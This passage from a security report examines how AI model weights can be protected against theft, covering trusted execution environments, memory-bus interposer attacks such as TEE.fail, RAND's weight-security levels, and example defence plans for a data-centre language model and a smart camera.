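In a prototype, the new scheme took 903 milliseconds to run one block of BERT, about the same as ArrowCloak's 923. The GPU's computation took about 5 milliseconds, and nearly all the rest was spent disguising the data, moving it between the TEE and the GPU, and undoing the disguise. The prototype's protected part ran in Python, so a finished product could be much faster, but judging by these figures, offloading to a GPU can save less time than the GPU's raw speed implies.

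### Bringing the fast chip inside

Designers split models because the fast chip is outside the TEE. Some newer systems extend the protection to that chip, so the whole model can stay inside.

In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with TrustZone, the TEE in many phones. Their system lets the protected software temporarily use the device's neural processing unit, a chip for AI calculations, and decrypts later parts of the model while earlier parts are already running. They tested it on a small single-board computer with models up to Llama 3 8B. The wait for the first token was 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer on average than for the same models running unprotected, depending on the model and task, and later tokens came 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly. Much of the 50-fold slowdown therefore comes from running without an accelerator and is not inherent to TEEs.

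TrustZone does not encrypt memory, however, so Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat model. Their system is meant to stop an owner who takes over the phone's software. An owner who could read the memory chips directly would find the weights unencrypted.

On servers, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode that works with a TEE on the main processor, and server TEEs encrypt memory. A model's owner can send weights to such a machine after checking its *attestation*, a signed report that the hardware is genuine and is running the expected software. The owner never sees the machine, so they rely on that signature when deciding whether to send the weights.

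### Attacks on the memory bus

All the partition studies above assume that the TEE itself is secure. Saini and colleagues treat it as a black box, and the others exclude side-channel attacks on it. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 show how large an assumption this is.

A server's processor keeps most of its data on separate memory modules, connected to it by wires called the memory bus. Each attack uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the first two devices, Battering RAM and WireTap, at $50 to $1,000.

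| Attack | Memory type | Cost | Access needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Reaches memory that Intel's and AMD's TEEs should protect |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | A device on the memory bus | Infers the contents of memory encrypted by Intel's SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | A device on the memory bus and control of the operating system | Extracts keys from Intel and AMD TEEs; passes Nvidia's attestation without protection |

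Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. Their board alters the electrical signals on the bus to reach memory locations that should be off limits. According to KU Leuven, the attack leaves no trace, and software cannot easily fix the problem because it lies in the hardware's design.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. They exploit the deterministic memory encryption in server TEEs, where the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker cannot decrypt the text but can see when it repeats and gradually work out which encrypted text stands for which value. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls this a step back from Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers. Intel changed the method to raise the amount of memory a TEE could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

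Earlier work had put the cost of listening to a memory bus at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They also needed control of the server's operating system. A company that runs its own servers already has that control, but the requirement would stop a technician who can open the machine but has no password.

AMD's newest server processors hide a protected program's encrypted memory from other software on the machine, because earlier attackers had learned secrets by watching it change. But a device attached to the memory bus can still read the encrypted memory, and Chuang and colleagues used one to recover a signing key from a protected virtual machine.

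The most serious result for the owner of an AI model is that attestations can be forged. The researchers extracted a fully updated Intel server's key for certifying attestations, which let them sign reports for a machine with no protection at all. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from someone else's computer as their own, and ran AI software, including a front end for a language model, outside any TEE while still passing the check. They did this without breaking into the GPU. SecurityWeek quotes their explanation that Nvidia's scheme relies on the processor's TEE as its anchor of trust.

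The researchers did not steal a model this way. But an owner who sends weights to any machine with a valid attestation could send them to a machine like this one. The attacker would then have the entire model and no longer need to query it, so the black-box baseline would not matter. The attacker needs physical access to only one genuine machine, because its key can sign reports for others. They can buy that machine instead of getting into a guarded data centre.

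### Who has to keep the attacker away from the machine

Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as out of scope. AMD gives that as its reason for planning no mitigations in its security bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Keysight notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks, and vendors of server TEEs expect the data centre's operator to provide physical security.

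The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects this defence. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His argument is strongest when the customer distrusts the operator, because vendors and cloud companies present confidential computing as a way to keep data secret even from the cloud provider, and the provider can open the server. KU Leuven says maintenance staff and people conducting government surveillance might also do so.

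Rob Stubbs, a reader commenting on Schneier's article, countered that TEEs still protect data from malicious software on the same machine and let customers check what is running. He argued that a processor can hardly guard an entire computer against physical attack, and that anyone who needs such protection should use equipment with anti-tamper mechanisms, such as the hardware security modules that banks and others use for their most sensitive keys.

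Both sides describe the products accurately, but they have different buyers in mind. A company that trusts its cloud provider and worries about hackers or other tenants gets much of the protection it pays for. A buyer who wants protection from the operator does not, because the exclusion covers the operator. Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain services had made the mistake of relying on the products for that protection. Their networks let anyone join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation, so the supposedly trusted machine could be in an attacker's home.

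The vendors do not appear to have changed their position in 2026. AMD's bulletin lists no revisions since its publication in October 2025, and Chuang and colleagues reported in 2026 that AMD and Intel still treat the attacks as out of scope. Intel told the researchers that updating the processor's built-in code could not change how current chips encrypt memory. A real fix would therefore need new hardware, and the researchers say strong encryption for such large memories needs more research.

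According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain services that use TEEs are introducing checks that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or are accepting only specific processors they know are in safe places. These measures restore the physical security that the vendors had assumed. They suit a model owner who rents machines from a trusted cloud company.

A location check does little for an owner whose model runs on a customer's premises. Google, for example, has a product for running Gemini on customers' own servers. A location check on such a server could at best confirm that it is in the customer's building, but the TEE is supposed to keep the weights from that same customer. Chuang and colleagues did not test this product.

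## Designing defences for an attacker with both kinds of access

An owner has to decide which attacker to design for before choosing between query limits, masking, TEEs and locked doors. One answer is always to assume the combined adversary. The argument runs as follows:

1. With the same goal, budget and prior knowledge, a combined adversary can carry out every attack open to an API-only or a physical-only adversary.
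2. A defence stops an adversary if none of the attacks open to that adversary reaches the goal.
3. A defence that stops the combined adversary therefore stops the other two.
4. The owner cannot be sure that an attacker will lack either kind of access.
5. The owner should therefore design for the combined adversary.

The third step follows from the first two, because a combined adversary can always leave the probe unused.

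A defence that stops the API-only adversary and the physical-only adversary may still fail against someone with both kinds of access. The neuron-switching attack on a microcontroller, for example, used chosen inputs, labels and electromagnetic emissions together. If separate teams test the interface and the chip, the product could pass both tests and still be vulnerable to that attack.

The first step assumes that the attackers have equal budgets. A defence that withstands a combined attacker with 50,000 queries may not withstand a customer who sends a million. To be safe, the owner has to assume an attacker with as many queries as any customer could send and as many traces as anyone near the hardware could take. There may be no real attacker with both, so the owner can end up with more protection than needed.

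### Cost, rarity and missing access

The most obvious objection is cost, because the third step does not account for the cost of stopping the combined adversary. In discussing the highest of RAND's five security levels (described below), *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that each extra layer of security costs a company much more than the last, while many of the benefits go to society.

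Suppose a countermeasure costs $2 million and lowers the chance of theft from 10 to 4 per cent. If a theft would cost the owner $20 million, the countermeasure saves the owner $1.2 million on average, which is less than it costs. If the theft would also do $30 million of harm to other people, the average total saving rises to $3 million, but the owner still has no commercial reason to pay. Cost is therefore a good reason for a company to protect a low-value model less, unless outsiders would bear most of the harm.

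A second objection is that attackers with both kinds of access are rare in some deployments. Few people can both query a cloud model and probe the machine it runs on. Horváth and colleagues also found that physical attacks depend heavily on the platform, so an attack that works on one chip may not work on another.

The more people who have a copy of a model, the more likely it is that at least one of them will extract it, even if such attackers are rare. If a company sells 100,000 cameras containing the same network, and one buyer in 50,000 is able and willing to extract it, the chance that at least one buyer does so is about 86 per cent. If the same proportion applied to 12 technicians in a server room, the chance would be about one in 4,000, although a rival could also try to bribe a technician. A lack of known cases does not prove that state attacks are rare. Many national security experts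 told Nevo and colleagues that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The third objection is that some good defences work only if the attacker lacks one kind of access. A locked server room doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside, nor does a query limit stop one who doesn't need queries. Anyone who applied the argument strictly would reject both defences.

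An owner can deal with a combined adversary by taking away one kind of access. If the hardware is in a locked room, a technician with an account but no key has only the access of an ordinary customer, and the interface defences have to stop them. But the owner may assume that attackers lack physical access without checking, as the blockchain services did when they trusted TEEs in strangers' homes.

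### What each defence assumes

Duddu and Rao match each attack in their scheme with possible defences. They suggest hardware changes against timing attacks, a ban on shared resources against cache attacks, and masking against power measurements. Against theft of functionality, they list coarser outputs, added noise, and an alert when one user has gained too much information. Their list doesn't cover what happens to a defence when an attacker combines methods.

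The table below gives a judgement for each adversary, based on the published attacks. The attacker wants to copy a neural network, and the physical-only attacker is assumed to know the inputs from another source. "Holds" means the defence stops the attacks it is meant for as long as its assumption is true. "Weakens" means the defence makes copying slower, costlier or less accurate.

| Defence | API-only | Physical-only | Combined | Deciding assumption |
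|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning only a label | Weakens | Does nothing | Weakens, but less | The hardware does not leak the hidden scores |
| Limiting or monitoring queries | Weakens | Does nothing | Weakens | Queries pass through a server the owner controls |
| Constant running time | Holds against timing | Weakens | Weakens | Time is the only useful signal |
| Shuffling and masking | Does nothing | Weakens | Weakens | The attacker cannot take enough traces to overcome the randomness |
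| Locked room | Does nothing | Holds | Weakens; the API remains | Nobody allowed inside is an attacker |
| Whole model in a TEE | Does nothing | Holds against software | Weakens; the API remains | Nobody attaches instruments to the machine |
| Disguised weights outside a TEE | Does nothing | Weakens at best | Weakens at best | Nobody finds a pattern in the disguise |
| Tamper-resistant enclosure | Does nothing | Holds | Weakens; the API remains | Nobody can open it without destroying the secrets |

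No single defence in the table protects against an attacker with both kinds of access. Those that protect against physical access don't stop attacks through the API, so an owner needs at least one defence for each kind.

The owner also needs to test the defences together, because one can undermine another. In the neuron-switching attack, the chip's protection against timing attacks made its emissions easier to read.

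### Hiding the facts that help most

An owner who cannot protect everything can hide the facts that would help a query attack most. Lee and colleagues recommend this after finding that a surrogate's input size mattered much more than its exact architecture. They suggest, but did not test, adding dummy rows and columns to the first layer's matrices so that a program counting the loops gets the wrong size.

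Only one layer would need extra computation. Making a 96-pixel picture look like a 128-pixel one would add about 78 per cent to that layer's computation, because the number of positions grows with the square of the width.

Hiding the size is most useful when the size is unusual, because an attacker can more easily guess a common one. If a model is equally likely to use any of four common sizes, hiding the size withholds only 2 bits of information.

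AIRAVATA's information-gain figures suggest a different order, with training settings first and weights last. Input size isn't on its list at all.

The two studies differ because Lee and colleagues changed a fact about the surrogate and measured how well the resulting copy worked, while Duddu and Rao's figures reflect only which published attacks reveal each attribute. Lee and colleagues' measurements are a better guide for an owner worried about surrogate training, at least for image classifiers. They don't apply to an attacker who solves for the weights, for whom the architecture matters more.

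Neither approach shows how much an owner would lose if someone stole the weights themselves, which is usually the bigger worry for a large language model.

### RAND's security levels

The RAND report by Nevo and colleagues (2024) gives two reasons for protecting the weights first. Anyone who has them needs only the architecture and enough computing power to use the model without restrictions. Weights are also easier to guard than an architecture, which many engineers need to know and any of them could remember.

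The report draws on interviews with 32 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, from exploiting unpatched software to a military takeover. It defines five levels of attacker, called operational capacities (OC), and five security levels (SL) meant to stop them.

| Attacker | Roughly equivalent to | Budget, up to | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
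| OC2: opportunistic professional | One capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an employee with inside access | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard state operation | 100 specialists, for a year, with state resources | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority state operation | 1,000 specialists, for years, with expertise ahead of public research | $1 billion | SL5 |

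Each capacity includes all the lower ones by definition, so a defence that stops one attacker also stops the weaker ones. The argument for the combined adversary uses the same logic. The exception is within OC3, where an employee and an outside gang each have strengths the other lacks. RAND therefore includes measures against both in SL3.

The experts also estimated how likely each method was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. These are some of the scores that Nevo and colleagues give:

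| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (inferring weights from answers) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distillation (training a copy on answers) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

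An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them. The scores are rough averages of very different opinions. Some experts thought model extraction was very easy, and others thought it was obviously infeasible. They also disagreed about side channels.

According to these scores, a thief would do better to target staff than to analyse the model's answers or the chip's signals. The report puts API attacks and side channels in separate categories and scores each method on its own, so it has no score for an attack that combines them.

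An attacker could use a side channel to steal the key that decrypts a large model's weights, even though many experts thought such channels were too slow to leak all of the weights themselves. A 256-bit key is about 30 billion times smaller than a terabyte of weights.

The distillation scores may already be too low. RAND marked them as likely to change quickly, and Anthropic has since reported large copying campaigns.

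### What the levels require

RAND generally assigns a defence to the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 for the method it counters. Limits on each account's queries therefore appear at SL3. SL4 adds random changes to outputs, protection against the simplest eavesdropping on emissions, and TEEs. SL5 adds constant running time and stronger measures against side channels. The TEE at SL4 has to withstand physical attacks, but RAND acknowledges that GPU TEEs did not do so in 2024.

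The report estimates that even at 100 tokens a second per account, extracting all of a frontier model's weights would probably take months. A simple count of bits gives a much longer time for one account. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so receiving a terabyte would take about 150 years. But 24,000 accounts, the number in Anthropic's report, could receive as many bits in just over two days. The main protection against that attacker is that nobody knows how to work out a large model's weights from its text.

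SL4 has a stricter limit on the total data leaving each protected installation. RAND gives the example of a yearly cap equal to 5 per cent of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second, which is enough for roughly 400 tokens of text per second. A popular service would need many separate installations to stay below the cap. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work within, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use.

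### Work on the framework since 2024

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of requirements for reaching it. They wrote the draft for a non-profit task force, founded in March 2025, that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The draft SL5 standard keeps the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connections. It limits the bandwidth leaving each enclave, requires shielding against electromagnetic emissions, and forbids anyone to work alone near the machines. The draft acknowledges security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic but notes that they don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Their participation shows interest in SL5, but it isn't evidence that either company has adopted it.

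The design is mainly for a company whose AI models do much of the company's research. It runs the model on a network with no outside connections, so outside customers have no API access. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of serving the public at SL5.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the framework's top level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to the methods companies use to build models. It lists 44 ways to steal such methods and renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level".

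Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a training method can be worth more than any single model, because a rival can reuse it. This gives owners a better reason to guard training information than AIRAVATA's ranking does. But the experts Brass-Gershovich's team consulted worried most about leaks through people, which masking a chip would not prevent.

### A language model in a guarded data centre

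Suppose a company runs a one-terabyte language model in its own data centre and sells access to the public. Its customers have only API access, and the most realistic threat from them is mass copying.

The company can return text without token scores, which the published attacks on a model's last layer use. It can also limit each account's use and look for suspicious patterns across accounts, as RAND recommends at SL3. These measures would slow copying and might catch large campaigns, but they would not stop every copier.

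A technician who buys an account is a combined adversary. To defend against one, the company could mask every calculation in the model, but the published attacks don't justify the extra computation. Horvath and colleagues fully recovered only the first layer of a small network running on the matrix units that large models use.

Masking the encryption makes more sense than masking the model, because it takes far less computation and the key is the more attractive target. The company can encrypt the stored weights, keep the key in dedicated hardware, and protect that hardware against side channels.

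The company also needs to stop technicians from attaching instruments. It can put the machines in a separate room, ban phones and laptops there, require two people for any work on the hardware, and inspect the machines for added parts. Inspections matter because the boards used in the memory-bus attacks are small and cheap. RAND asks for monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices at SL3 and suggests weekly inspections of isolated machines at SL5.

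A TEE is still worth using against malicious software and remote administrators, but the company should not count on it to stop a technician with an interposer.

This plan depends on nobody being able to attach an instrument unnoticed. If researchers recover most of a trained network from a data-centre GPU, the company should reconsider masking the model.

If the company also installs the model on a customer's premises, the plan no longer works because the customer controls physical access. RAND proposes a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and allow only approved operations, but it knew of no such device in 2024. It also notes that the device would not prevent abuse of the API. Until such hardware exists, the company has to trust the customer, install a less valuable model or refuse the sale.

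### A vision model inside a camera

Suppose a company sells 100,000 cameras, each with the same small network for recognising people. RAND's practical guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* advises owners to store weights on secure servers instead of local devices. The company can't follow that advice if the cameras have to work without a connection.

Every buyer has physical access to the camera, can put pictures in front of its lens, and can see how it responds. Query limits are of little use because a camera that analyses ten pictures a second can process 60,000 in 100 minutes, as many as Lee and colleagues used for each copy in their main tests. If the camera works offline, nobody can monitor those pictures either.

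The simplest attack is to copy the weights directly from the camera's memory, so the company should prevent that first. It can encrypt the stored weights and use *secure boot*, which makes the chip run only software the maker has signed. *Read-out protection* stops outsiders from copying the chip's internal memory. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites a survey that found these hardware protections practical on microcontrollers, while masking and obfuscation needed too much computing power.

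Giving each camera its own encryption key is sensible but has limited value here. All the cameras contain the same weights, so a thief needs to break into only one.

Hiding the input size is a low priority. Lee and colleagues measured it with a program running on the same processor as the model, and secure boot should keep such a program off the camera. A buyer with a probe might still learn the size, or guess it if it is common.

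Even with these protections, a buyer can still train a surrogate on the camera's responses or measure the chip while it runs. Physical attacks have succeeded most fully on microcontrollers. The company should therefore assume that someone will eventually copy the network, and limit what the copy is worth.

One defence is to divide the work between the camera and a server. The camera can detect that a person is present and send the picture to the server, where a more valuable model checks whether the person is an employee. The company can then limit and monitor queries to the valuable model. The drawbacks are that the camera needs a connection to identify employees, and its owner has to let pictures leave the building.

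A copy could also help a burglar find clothing that stops the camera from detecting the wearer. The burglar could test the clothing on a shop-bought camera before trying it at someone else's building. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reviewed 71 papers and found that such adversarial attacks made up about a third of the attack literature, yet none of the defence papers addressed them. A customer with something valuable to protect should add a sensor that doesn't rely on the same network, such as a switch that detects when a door opens.
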